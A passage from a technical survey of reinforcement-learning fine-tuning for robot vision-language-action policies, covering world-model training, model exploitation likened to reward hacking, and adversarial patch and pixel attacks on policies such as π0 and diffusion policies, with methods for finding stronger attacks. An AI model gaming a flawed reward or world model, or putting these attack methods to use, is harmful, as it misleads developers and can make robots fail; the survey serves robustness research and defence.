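RIPT-VLA was also trained with reinforcement learning after imitation learning, but it did no better than OpenVLA-OFT in the LIBERO-Plus tests by Fei and colleagues. Both succeeded in just under 60% of rollouts with a changed camera and about 37% with a changed starting pose. Over the whole released benchmark, RIPT-VLA scored 68.4% and OpenVLA-OFT 69.6%. These figures compare performance before and after reinforcement learning only if RIPT-VLA started from the same OpenVLA-OFT checkpoints, which is unconfirmed, so differences of about a point mean little.

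The camera result is compatible with the other study, which found no special benefit for vision and never moved the camera. The starting-pose result is harder to reconcile, because PPO raised success there from 33.9% to 79.7%.

One likely reason is that OpenVLA-OFT had little left to learn on the standard tasks. At a success rate of 97%, about 78% of groups of eight rollouts contain no failures, and an algorithm that compares rollouts within a group learns nothing from those groups. Liu and colleagues began with a much weaker policy, so PPO had many failures to learn from.

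The two policies probably also met different situations in training. The standard LIBERO tasks vary only slightly in their starting positions, and a policy that nearly always succeeds stays close to the demonstrated paths. Liu and colleagues used varied scenes, and their plots show that the PPO policy covered more of the workspace and a wider range of hand orientations than the demonstrations did. The PPO policy had never started from a new pose in training, but it had probably passed through similar poses while making mistakes.

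The algorithm and the range of tasks also differ, so these explanations remain guesses. Training OpenVLA-OFT once with PPO and once with imitation, on the same scenes with varied object positions, would separate the effect of reward from the effect of variety.

### Imitation as a starting point and as a constraint

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) reran the pick-and-place study in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, which provides some evidence on the role of the starting point. They trained an imitation policy on 2,000 demonstrations, then compared several ways of combining it with PPO. The table gives success rates in percent.

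| Training | PPO steps | Training conditions | Execution | Language | Vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | – | 82 | 46 | 60 | 74 |
| PPO | 1 million | 75 | 67 | 62 | 65 |
| PPO | 2 million | 92 | 82 | 75 | 76 |
| PPO started from the imitation policy | 1 million | 87 | 51 | 69 | 78 |
| PPO with a penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1 million | 93 | 79 | 76 | 76 |
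| PPO with an added imitation loss | 1 million | 91 | 74 | 73 | 74 |

PPO raised the imitation policy's success on execution tests only from 46% to 51%. Plain PPO, which started from the lightly trained model, reached 67% in the same number of steps. A policy that closely fits its demonstrations may be hard to move away from them, which would also help explain the RIPT-VLA result.

The penalty worked much better. It has the form

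β · KL(π_imitation ‖ π),

which is large when the new policy gives little probability to actions that the imitation policy favours. Poyarkov and colleagues kept β at 0.6 for the first 100,000 steps and lowered it to zero by step 300,000. Early on, when the policy seldom earns a reward, the penalty tells it roughly what to do. Later it is free to leave the demonstrations behind. With the penalty, PPO matched the average result of the 2-million-step run on the changed conditions in half the steps, though it also needed the 2,000 demonstrations.

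The choice of β needs care. Success across the changed conditions was 64% for PPO with no penalty, 52% with β = 0.1 and 63% with β = 0.3. There is no obvious reason why a weak penalty should be worse than none. Poyarkov and colleagues used only one or two training runs per setting, so some of this may be chance.

### Unstable training

PPO can also ruin a policy. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, trained Octo-small, a compact VLA, on ten simulated tasks. Imitation of ten demonstrations per task gave an average success rate of 70%. Plain PPO averaged 24% and failed completely on five of the tasks. Its critic begins untrained, so the early advantages are mostly noise, and following them can destroy skills before the policy has learned anything better. (Plain PPO received none of the ten demonstrations, so a weaker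 start may explain part of the difference.)

Their remedy is an imitation loss whose examples improve over time. The buffer of examples starts with the ten demonstrations. Whenever the policy succeeds in no more steps than the slowest demonstration took, that rollout joins the buffer. At training step t, the PPO loss has the weight

tanh(t / 40,000),

so training begins as pure imitation and PPO has 76% of its full weight by step 40,000. This version succeeded in 93% of rollouts, compared with 89% for imitation of 100 demonstrations per task.

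Wang and colleagues tested the buffer separately on only one task. Leaving it unchanged there improved only marginally on imitation, and adding every self-generated rollout reduced performance by about 10%. A fixed set of demonstrations stabilises training at first but limits the policy once it performs better than the demonstrations.

### Practising in simulation without forgetting the real robot

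Forgetting is a particular danger when the policy practises in a simulator and works in a real room. The reward depends only on simulated success, so nothing prevents an update from spoiling the policy's response to real camera images. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, counter this by adding imitation of real demonstrations to every update:

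total loss = reinforcement learning loss in simulation + β × imitation loss on real data.

They collected 20 to 50 real demonstrations for each of four tabletop tasks and generated 1,000 simulated ones per task. They first trained the policies to imitate both sets, then trained them with the combined loss. They used PPO for OpenVLA and ReinFlow for π0.5, updating only the action expert in π0.5. The table gives average success on the real robot.

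| Policy | Imitation, real data | Imitation, real and simulated data | With reinforcement learning added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 9.1% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| π0.5 | 26.7% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

The gains varied by task. π0.5 opened a drawer in 65% of trials, up from 10%. Its success rate at picking and placing rose from 68.8% to 81.3%, but with 64 trials per method, that difference could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues also tested only one trained checkpoint per condition.

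Real data and simulated demonstrations were both necessary. When π0.5 trained without any real data, it succeeded in 6.3% of real pick-and-place trials. Removing real data only from the reinforcement learning stage also lowered success substantially, which is consistent with forgetting. When the policy had not first imitated simulated demonstrations, it still had almost no success in the simulator after three million steps, because it hardly ever earned a reward.

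Adding visual variety to the recordings did not have the same effect. Shi and colleagues used a video generator to make 1,000 altered versions of the real pick-and-place recordings, and a policy trained to imitate both these and the originals scored 67.2%. The altered recordings show new scenery but the same movements, whereas practice in the simulator adds new movements.

They then replaced the objects with unfamiliar kinds and, separately, started the real arm from new poses. Of the three versions of π0.5, the one trained with reinforcement learning lost the least performance in both tests. In simulation, Liu and colleagues also found one of PPO's largest advantages when starting poses changed. The real-arm result is a first sign that this benefit carries over to hardware, but it comes from only one task and one robot.

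## Training inside a learned world model

Practice in a simulator spares the robot, but someone has to build the simulator first. A world model learned from recordings can take its place, and the policy then practises on rollouts that the model generates. Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues (2025), in *DiWA*, used this approach to fine-tune diffusion policies that had first learned by imitation. Their loop has four stages:

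1. **Learn the world model.** A person operated a simulated arm for six hours without a set task, which produced about 500,000 time steps. From these recordings, the model learned to compress camera images into short lists of numbers and to predict how an action changes them.
2. **Generate rollouts.** The policy, which had imitated 50 demonstrations per skill, picks an action. The model predicts the next state, the policy responds to that prediction, and so on.
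3. **Improve the policy.** A classifier estimates the probability that a predicted state shows success, and this estimate serves as the reward. PPO then updates the policy, treating each denoising step as a decision.
4. **Check the result.** The updated policy runs in the environment that the model imitates.

On eight tasks in CALVIN, a simulated tabletop benchmark, DiWA raised average success from 55% to 84% after 5 million imagined steps per skill. DPPO, which trains in the environment itself, needed about 2.5 million steps in total to match this when it started from the same policies. Chandra and colleagues count DiWA's environment interactions as zero, which leaves out the half-million steps of recorded play, though all eight skills share that recording.

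They repeated the procedure on a real robot arm with four hours of play, and success improved substantially on all three skills they tried. Each trial began from a fixed scene and arm position, so the results show greater skill but don't measure robustness to changed scenes.

### How training finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a robot can reach a cup by a careful route that succeeds 80% of the time, both in reality and in the world model. A shortcut clips the edge of a box and succeeds 20% of the time in reality. In the model, the arm often passes through the box, so the shortcut succeeds 90% of the time. Training on the model's rollouts gradually shifts the policy towards the shortcut.

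| Share of rollouts using the shortcut | Success in the model | Real success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 82.5% | 65% |
| 50% | 85% | 50% |
| 100% | 90% | 20% |

For each percentage point the policy gains in the world model, it loses six in the real environment, while the training curve rises throughout. This is model exploitation, in which an error in the world model leads training to select a policy that performs worse in the real environment.

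Testing the model on held-out recordings could easily miss the problem. If 5 of every 100 recorded rollouts take the shortcut, the model's success estimate is wrong by 70 points for those five and correct for the rest, so the average error is 3.5 points. Training then moves the policy towards the few rollouts the model gets wrong.

The model doesn't have to be perfect to avoid this. The true figure for the shortcut is 20%, but any estimate below 80% would have led to the right choice.

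### Why some misranking is almost unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by this kind of ranking error. Let J be a policy's expected return. A world model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π).

In the example, π is the careful route and π′ is the shortcut. The main theorem shows that such a pair exists in any environment with finitely many states and actions, provided the available policies include some policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. The exceptions are when all the available policies have the same value in the model or in reality, and when their ranking by value is the same in both. Restricting the choice to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not remove the problem.

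The proof is based on small changes to a policy. If some change raises the real return and lowers the model's return, a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give the misranked pair. If no such change exists for any policy in the set, the two rankings must agree completely, which is one of the exceptions.

Reward hacking is the same kind of inversion, but the error is in the reward instead of the environment. A policy that scores better does worse at what its designers wanted. Skalse and colleagues proved a similar theorem about rewards in 2022, and the new proof covers both cases. Any exploited pair can also serve as an example of reward hacking if we keep the real environment and construct a reward that favours the situations π′ visits more often than π does. The reverse does not always work, because if the reward depends only on the action and the policies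 ignore the state, the next state affects neither the reward nor the policies' actions. A wrong reward can then still mislead training, but a wrong world model cannot.

Skalse and colleagues showed that, for a finite list of policies and under mild conditions, some imperfect rewards never reverse a ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds that the same conditions do not guarantee a corresponding world model, and presents this as bad news. But in its counterexample, every possible world model ranks the three policies correctly, so exploitation cannot occur.

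The theorem guarantees only that a misranked pair of policies exists, and the two may succeed 80.0% and 80.1% of the time. It does not establish whether training will reach a harmful pair, or whether the final policy will be worse than the initial one. DiWA's policies improved even though their world model was surely imperfect. The theorem may not apply to a neural network with fewer parameters than the environment has states, because such a network cannot adjust its action probabilities independently in every state. Such a network could still exploit the world model's errors.

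### The safe horizon

A more useful question is how large a misranking can be. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model ε-exploitable if reality prefers π by more than ε and the model prefers π′ by more than ε. Its bound assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model uses the true reward function. The model's error δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the real and predicted probability of any set of next states. With a discount factor γ, the effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter. No misranking larger than ε can occur if h is at most

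H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The formula comes from a limit on how far the model's estimate of any policy's return can be from the truth:

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

If both preferences exceed ε, the errors on the two policies add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error exceeds ε. H is the horizon at which B equals ε. The table shows B for a model with δ = 0.01.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon and highest possible return | Largest error B | Share of highest return |
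| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.19 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 16.4 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.7 | 50% |

The bound is tight because some model reaches it. Suppose holding a cup earns 1 per step. One grip never slips, the other loses the cup for good with probability 0.01 at each step, and the model swaps the two. At an effective horizon of 11, the secure grip earns 11 and the slippery one 10, but the model predicts the reverse. The formula gives the same limit, since H(1, 0.01) = 11.

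Most models do better than the worst case. In two small examples with an effective horizon of 10, the largest actual misrankings were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with bounds of 8.79 and 8.52.

The bound is also hard to apply to a robot. Because δ is a maximum, a single badly predicted situation determines it, even if the policy never reaches that situation. The problem is worse with continuous positions. If a cup lands at 10.0 centimetres and the model predicts 10.1 with certainty, the real and predicted distributions have no outcome in common, so δ is 1 and H is only 1 + ε. A learned success classifier adds errors that the formula leaves out. The result explains why looking fewer steps ahead is safer, but a developer can't use it to work out how many steps are safe on a particular robot.

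### Short rollouts, ensembles and penalties

Developers can start imagined rollouts from recorded states and stop them after a few steps, before errors build up. However, a ten-step rollout cannot show a cup falling at step 40, so a critic has to estimate what happens after the cut-off, and its estimates also contain errors.

An ensemble is a group of world models trained separately. Where they disagree, at least some of them must be wrong, so training can subtract a penalty for disagreement:

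score = average prediction − λ × standard deviation.

Suppose three models predict success rates of 100%, 90% and 65% for the shortcut, and 79%, 80% and 81% for the careful route. The shortcut has the higher average, 85% against 80%. With λ = 1, the penalty for disagreement lowers the shortcut's score to about 70% and the careful route's to about 79%, so training chooses the careful route. MOReL, an offline method from 2020, goes further and ends an imagined rollout when it reaches a transition the model is too uncertain about. Neither method helps if all the models make the same mistake, which may well happen when they are trained on the same recordings. If each model wrongly predicts 90% for the shortcut, for example, the penalty is zero.

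In DiWA, Chandra and colleagues instead penalised the policy for departing from the behaviour it had learned by imitation, to limit exploitation. If the pretrained policy seldom takes the shortcut, a strong enough penalty keeps it rare. However, DiWA's main results do not separate the penalty's effect from that of the rest of the method.

### Discounting suspect rollouts

Some world models generate video, and their errors are often visible: an object drifts, or a gripper moves in a way the commands could not have caused. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a detector that gives each generated clip a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, then reduced the reward accordingly:

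adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × reward.

Suppose H is 0.5 for the shortcut and 0.1 for the careful route. With α = 0.3, their rewards fall from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.765 and 0.776, so the careful route has a slightly higher reward. With α = 0.1, they fall only to 0.855 and 0.792, and the policy still learns the shortcut.

To train the detector, Chen and colleagues fed recorded actions into the world model and compared the generated frames with the recorded ones. They combined measures of visual content, depth, motion and image quality into a target score. During policy training, the detector needs only the generated clip, the actions and earlier images. On 50 clips that people had labelled, it ranked a hallucinated clip as more suspect than a sound one 94% of the time. Ranking by image quality alone was right only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture does not indicate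 a correct prediction.

The formula has two weaknesses. A failed rollout gets a reward of 0 whatever its score, so a hallucinated failure still discourages a good action as much as a real one would. And GRPO, the training algorithm, rescales rewards within each group of rollouts, so the adjustment has no effect if all the rollouts in a group are equally suspect.

Chen and colleagues started from OpenVLA-OFT trained on one demonstration per LIBERO task. They compared HaWMPO with two earlier methods that also train policies in generated video. WMPO uses GRPO without a hallucination score. WoVR starts rollouts from keyframes and normally keeps updating the world model as the policy changes, but Chen and colleagues trained each world model only once. The table gives success rates after 200 steps of reinforcement learning.

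| Suite | Imitation only | WMPO | WoVR with a fixed world model | HaWMPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 61.5% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 54.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Object | 36.3% | 48.0% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Average | 48.7% | 56.8% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

The WoVR figures are identical to those Chen and colleagues report for HaWMPO without its detector. The detector therefore accounts for only 2.8 points of the 15-point gain over imitation, and practising in the world model accounts for the rest. The detector clearly helped on the Spatial suite, but on the Object suite the version without it was ahead after 120 steps, 54.2% to 52.8%. Raising α from 0.3 to 1 increased success on the Goal suite to 66.2%, but choosing α by its test result overstates how well the method would do on new tasks.

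On a real G1 humanoid robot, the imitation policy succeeded in 27 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and HaWMPO in 32. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

### Refreshing the model with real data

A world model that is accurate for the original policy can become inaccurate as training changes the policy. To correct it, developers can run the current policy on the robot, add the new rollouts to the data, and retrain the model before they continue training the policy. If half of 20 real rollouts take the shortcut, about eight of those ten will fail, and these failures supply the data the model was missing.

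DiWA keeps its world model frozen, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that errors in it persist throughout training, where the policy can exploit them. Chen and colleagues' comparison cannot show how much updating the world model would help, because it omits WoVR's updates. Their main experiments also don't vary the length of rollouts or use an ensemble of world models, so it remains unclear how much each of those remedies helps VLAs on its own. Updating the world model requires the robot to try out behaviour that may be unsafe.

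### Generating hard cases on purpose

Developers can also use a world model to find situations that a policy might handle badly. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) used a diffusion model to generate low-return rollouts so that the policy could learn to handle them. Their method, AD-RRL, uses diffusion only for the world model. The policy is an ordinary network trained from scratch with reinforcement learning.

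Instead of the average return, the method tries to maximise the average over the worst share α of rollouts, known as the conditional value at risk:

CVaR_α = E[Z, given that Z ≤ VaR_α],

where Z is the return and VaR_α is the return that marks off the worst share. Suppose one policy returns 10 in eight rollouts out of ten and 0 in the other two, while a second always returns 7. The first has the better average, 8 against 7. With α = 0.2, however, its score is 0 and the second policy's is 7.

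CVaR is also the lowest average an adversary could produce by changing how likely each rollout is, provided that no rollout becomes more than 1/α times as likely. With α = 0.2, a policy with a good CVaR therefore still does well on average if its bad outcomes become up to five times as common.

To produce bad rollouts, Foffano and colleagues shift each denoising step towards a lower predicted return:

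new mean = old mean − c × Σ × g,

where g is the gradient of the predicted return, Σ is the variance of that step's noise and c sets the strength. They choose c to respect the 1/α limit. Their calculation applies the limit at the centre of each shifted step, so an unusual random draw can exceed it, and the samples only approximate the worst share. The method alternates between collecting real data, retraining the diffusion model and updating the policy on generated rollouts of ten steps.

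AD-RRL was trained on five simulated control tasks with fixed physics, then tested with different masses, friction, gravity or motor strength. In most of these tests, it matched or outperformed the alternatives, including PolyGRAD, the diffusion method on which it builds. Its performance still fell under some extreme changes, such as a much heavier cart in a pole-balancing task. With the original physics, training for robustness reduced performance little or not at all. AD-RRL scored 4,358 on a walking task, compared with 3,489 for PolyGRAD, and 3,280 on a hopping task, compared with 3,347.

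Training AD-RRL took almost four days on a data-centre graphics card, compared with about two and a half days for PolyGRAD and half an hour for PPO on a laptop. When Foffano and colleagues gave the methods without a world model twice as much data, one of them, M2TD3, outperformed AD-RRL on the walking task under changed physics. M2TD3 trains against the worst physics in a range chosen in advance.

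Training on the worst predicted rollouts does not protect a policy from a model that assigns high probability to wrong outcomes. In the shortcut example, the model predicts failure in 10% of shortcut rollouts and 20% of careful ones. With α = 0.5, the method uses only the worst half of each set, in which 80% of shortcut rollouts and 60% of careful rollouts succeed. It would therefore still choose the shortcut, and only real data can correct that ranking.

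### Exposing exploitation before deployment

The most direct check is to run the policy in the real environment before and after training in the world model, from the same starting states, and compare both results with the model's predictions. A few trials can reveal a large error. Ten attempts would produce five or fewer successes about 0.2% of the time if the shortcut really succeeded 90% of the time, but more than 99% of the time at its true rate of 20%. Detecting smaller errors may take hundreds of rollouts.

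Developers should compare imagined and real success at several points during training, because imagined success can keep rising after real success starts to fall. Chandra and colleagues likewise say that intermediate versions need testing on the physical robot. If developers choose the version with the best real results, they need fresh rollouts to estimate its success rate, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

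When a policy succeeds in the world model but fails in reality, the developer can look for the fault by replaying the real actions in the model and running the success classifier on the real images from the failed rollout. If the classifier labels those images a success, the reward is wrong. If it labels them a failure but the replay ends in an imagined success, the world model is wrong.

A second world model, trained on different recordings and preferably with a different network, can be used to screen a policy before it is tried on a robot. A policy whose success rate drops sharply in the second model is suspect. Even if both models predict success, they may be wrong in the same way, so the policy's first real trials should take place where a failure would do little harm.

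## Testing and defending against adversarial inputs

A policy trained inside a world model can find and exploit the model's rare errors, and an attacker can search for a policy's errors in much the same way. An adversarial input is an observation deliberately altered to make a policy fail. Unless noted otherwise, researchers trained the policies in this section by imitation and tested them in simulation.

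### The average case and the worst case

A test with new lighting or a moved camera estimates how often a policy π succeeds under changes that nobody designed to be harmful. A worst-case test looks for the most damaging change δ within some permitted set:

- ordinary robustness = average of success(π, δ) over changes drawn at random
- worst-case robustness = minimum of success(π, δ) over all permitted changes.

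Random testing can miss failures that an attacker could find. If one pattern in 10,000 makes a robot fail, 500 rollouts with random patterns have a 95% chance of missing every such pattern. An attacker who has the policy's weights can search more efficiently by using gradients to identify which changes to the image would alter the action most.

Testers cannot try every permitted change to a policy's inputs. A successful attack proves that the policy is vulnerable, but an unsuccessful one may have failed only because it searched poorly. The policy's success rate under attack is therefore an upper limit on its worst-case robustness.

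A threat model states what the tester assumes about the attacker:

- **What the attacker may alter.** This could be the whole camera image, a small area covered by a sticker, or the instruction.
- **By how much.** A common limit lets every pixel change by at most ε. With ε = 0.03, that is about 8 of the usual 255 brightness levels. A sticker can change its own pixels completely but no others.
- **With what knowledge.** The attacker may have the policy's weights, or only a similar policy on which to prepare the attack. A strict test also assumes that the attacker knows about any defence.

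It also matters whether the attacker must prepare one fixed pattern in advance or can compute a new one for each image. Every test needs a control with a random pattern of the same size, since covering part of the view may hurt performance by itself.

### Measured damage

Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, attacked published diffusion policies on six manipulation tasks, using the policies' weights and changing each pixel by at most 3% of its range. One policy for moving a can succeeded in 92% of rollouts without interference and 88% with random noise. Adding the same computed pattern to every image reduced its success rate to between 8% and 10%, depending on the attacker's aim, and computing a new pattern for each image reduced it to at most 2%. Fixed patterns did less damage when the task was lifting a cube, where the same policy design, trained on data from skilled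 demonstrators, still succeeded in at least 80% of rollouts.

They also put patches covering about 5% of the image on the simulated table. A random patch lowered one policy's success rate with the can from 98% to 90%, and a computed patch lowered it to 16%. On Tool-Hang, however, most of the damage to another policy came from having an unfamiliar object in view, since a random patch alone lowered its success rate from 86% to 12% and the computed patch lowered it to 2%.

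Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *How vulnerable is my policy?*, compared five types of behaviour-cloned policy. These were regression, Diffusion Policy, LSTM-GMM (which outputs a mixture of bell curves), IBC (which scores candidate actions and picks the best) and VQ-BET (which chooses from a learned codebook of actions). They prepared one fixed pattern against each policy, then tried it on the others. The table gives scores on Push-T, where 1 is perfect.

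| Policy tested | Random noise | Pattern made for regression | Made for LSTM-GMM | Made for IBC | Made for Diffusion Policy | Made for VQ-BET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| IBC | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
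| VQ-BET | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Every policy did badly against the pattern made for it. Most also did badly against patterns made for other policies, so an attacker without a policy's weights could still do harm. The exception was Diffusion Policy, which succeeded on the Lift task in every rollout with other policies' patterns and in none with its own.

Patil and colleagues' results support the claim that attacks prepared on other types of policy transfer poorly to diffusion policies. This is narrower than their conclusion that diffusion policies are the most robust of the five, because the protection disappears when the attacker has the diffusion policy's weights, which developers often publish. They also found that executing more actions per observation made the policy more robust, probably because it then used fewer altered images. However, the policy also reacts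 more slowly when something in the scene moves.

### False robustness

A policy has false robustness if it survives an attack only because the search for adversarial inputs was poor. False robustness is easy to mistake for real robustness in generative policies.

Random sampling makes the attacker's gradient noisy. This slows the search for an attack but doesn't remove the policy's weakness, because the attacker can average many estimates. Suppose brightening a pixel has a true effect of 1 on the attacker's objective, but each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. A single estimate has the wrong sign 46% of the time, while an average of 400 estimates has the wrong sign 2% of the time.

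The other reason is that a chain of sampling steps can flatten the gradient. Let s be the visual evidence that the free route is on the right, and suppose the sampler turns it into a steering action of tanh(10s). At s = 0.5, the action is almost exactly 1 and the slope is 0.0018. Judging by that slope, lowering s by 0.6 would change the action by about 0.001, but the action actually becomes −0.76, a turn to the left. An attacker who measures only the final action therefore has almost no gradient to follow, but can get a clear direction by targeting s directly.

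Chen and colleagues observed a large difference of this kind on a single Lift policy. They tried three ways of forcing one particular wrong movement, each with the same pixel limit and number of search steps.

| Search | Time per attack | Success left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through the whole denoising chain | about 67 seconds | 52% |
| Through a shortened chain | about 5.8 seconds | 24% |
| Without running the chain | about 1.3 seconds | 2% |

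A tester who stopped after the first search would have greatly overestimated the policy's robustness.

Another warning sign in Patil and colleagues' results is that, on Lift, fixed patterns did more damage than patterns recomputed for each image. The fixed patterns left the regression and diffusion policies with success rates of 0%, while the recomputed ones left them with 48% and 25%. An attacker who can recompute the pattern could always reuse the fixed one, so if both attacks had the same size limit, the supposedly stronger search must have missed much better patterns.

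### Flow-matching VLAs

In *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), π0 looked unusually robust. Across 17 kinds of change, including dead pixels, reworded instructions and errors in the executed movements, its success rate was 27.9 points higher than OpenVLA's. It was also 5.1 points higher than that of π0-FAST, which shares π0's backbone but generates action tokens, so Guo and colleagues suspect that π0's continuous action head helps. (Under the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus, π0-FAST did much better than π0.)

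In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) argue that the robustness of flow-matching VLAs is "largely illusory" because earlier attacks ignored how these policies generate actions. They attacked π0 and π0.5 with a patch in the wrist camera's view. They used the models' weights to prepare each patch on LIBERO's Spatial suite, then applied it unchanged to all four suites. The table shows the share of normal success that each attack removed.

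| Attack | π0 | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random patch | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Earlier attack on the final action | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Earlier attack on the image encoder | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| Tae and Lee's attack on the sampling process | 99.8% | 99.3% |

Without a patch, π0 succeeded in 95.0% of rollouts and π0.5 in 97.3%, so their attack left both with less than 1%. The patch covered about 2% of π0's wrist image and 8% of π0.5's. (The encoder attack on π0 also used the larger size.)

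The averages for the earlier attacks obscure some stronger individual runs. On the Spatial suite, the attack on π0.5's final action removed an average of 34.7% of normal success, with a standard deviation of 46.2 over three runs. Those figures are consistent with one patch that made every rollout fail and two that made about 2% fail. An attacker would keep the best patch, so the maximum over several runs is more informative than the mean.

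Tae and Lee also found that attacking several sampling steps together can weaken the attack. With three steps, the patch removed 77.5% of π0's success instead of 99.8%, because changes that disturbed one step partly cancelled changes that disturbed another.

In the five π0 rollouts examined closely, the patched robot closed its gripper within the first seven control steps and kept moving its arm without coming near the object. A robot that moves about with a closed gripper may do more harm than one that freezes.

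The two studies are compatible, because a policy can do well on average over random changes and still fail completely under one chosen by an attacker. Tae and Lee did not run their comparison on an autoregressive VLA, so their results don't show whether flow matching is more or less vulnerable than token generation. The attack also depends on having the target model's weights. Patches prepared on π0 removed at most 8.9% of π0.5's success, and patches prepared on π0.5 removed 24.7% of π0's. Tae and Lee describe the patch as physically realisable, but they pasted it into the same place in every simulated image, which is easier than printing a sticker that works under changing light and viewing angles.

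### Realistic changes of meaning

Limits on how much each pixel can change make attacks easy to compare, but they exclude many changes that would mislead an agent. In a greyscale image of 84 × 84 pixels, a limit of 15 brightness levels allows noise of that size on every pixel. Erasing a distant pedestrian might change just 20 pixels by 150 levels each, which is ten times the limit but averages only 0.4 levels over the image. A defence trained to ignore faint noise is not trained to handle this kind of change.

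*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, an attack that uses a diffusion model to generate realistic images that lead the agent to choose worse actions. One version follows the true history of the rollout but alters something important, such as whether a pedestrian is present. The other generates a consistent imaginary history, for example one in which the car has already passed the crossing. The attacker sees the true state, controls the whole camera feed, and knows both the policy and its defences.

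The attacked agents were trained by reinforcement learning to choose among a few discrete actions, so the generative models here are part of the attack and some of the defences. SA-DQN is trained to respond smoothly to small image changes, while DP-DQN and DMBP clean the observations with diffusion models. The table gives average rewards in Freeway, a road-crossing video game, and AirSim, a driving simulator. Without an attack, the undefended agent scored 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in AirSim.

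| Agent | Freeway, true history | Freeway, imaginary history | AirSim, true history | AirSim, imaginary history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Against ordinary pixel attacks on Freeway, DP-DQN scored 28.5 to 30.8, even when every pixel could change by 15 levels. SHIFT reduced its score to 21.8 or 10.6. The cleaners use recent observations to estimate what the current image should look like. When the attacker has replaced those observations too, the false image agrees with them, so the cleaner has little basis for correcting it.

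Some defences clearly helped against SHIFT, although Sun and colleagues write that it breaks all known defences. Three defended agents kept more than half of the normal Freeway score under the true-history attack, which cut the undefended agent's score to almost zero.

SHIFT also assumes a very powerful attacker. No training method can teach a policy to brake for a pedestrian who appears in none of its inputs. The defense would need a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a second sensor. Sun and colleagues note that even one true observation could reveal that the history is imaginary. The true-history version stays closer to reality, but objects that vanish abruptly can reveal the attack.

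### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the training loop. For each example, the search finds a harmful change within the permitted set, and the policy then learns to act correctly despite it:

minimise the average of [ max over permitted δ of loss(o + δ, a) ],

where o is the observation and a the demonstrated action.

Guo and colleagues adapted this idea to flow matching, but they search for harmful changes to the demonstrated actions rather than to the images. Their loss adds a term for the altered actions to the usual one:

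ordinary flow-matching loss + λ × flow-matching loss on the worst altered actions.

Another term trains the policy to choose the same action when the image or instruction changes but the task does not. An algorithm tracks which type of change currently harms the policy most and trains on that type more often.

Across the 17 kinds of change tested, the method raised success by 12.6 points with π0's design and 10.4 with OpenVLA's. On a real robot arm under four types of disturbance, its success rate was 65.6 points above π0's with 25 demonstrations and 30 points above it with 100. The weight λ balances robustness against ordinary accuracy, but these gains were measured under altered conditions, so they do not show how much accuracy is lost when nothing has changed. None of the 17 tests used an image pattern computed against the finished policy, so the gains are evidence of robustness to disturbances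 rather than to an informed attacker.

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) proposes adversarially training only the image encoder. Training alternates between strengthening a patch and teaching the encoder to resist it, and regularly restarts from a random patch so that the encoder doesn't just learn to ignore one pattern. The encoder attack in Tae and Lee's comparison comes from the same paper and removed only 1.5% of π0.5's success, so withstanding it would be weak evidence of safety. A convincing test would compute a new patch against the retrained encoder and the rest of the policy together.

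SA-DQN faced an attacker who knew about its defence. Training for smooth responses helped SA-DQN on Freeway, but in AirSim it scored lower under SHIFT than the undefended agent.

### Cleaning the observations

Diffusion purification adds noise to an incoming image to mask the attacker's pattern, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and restore a plausible image. Too little noise leaves the pattern intact, while too much erases details the policy needs.

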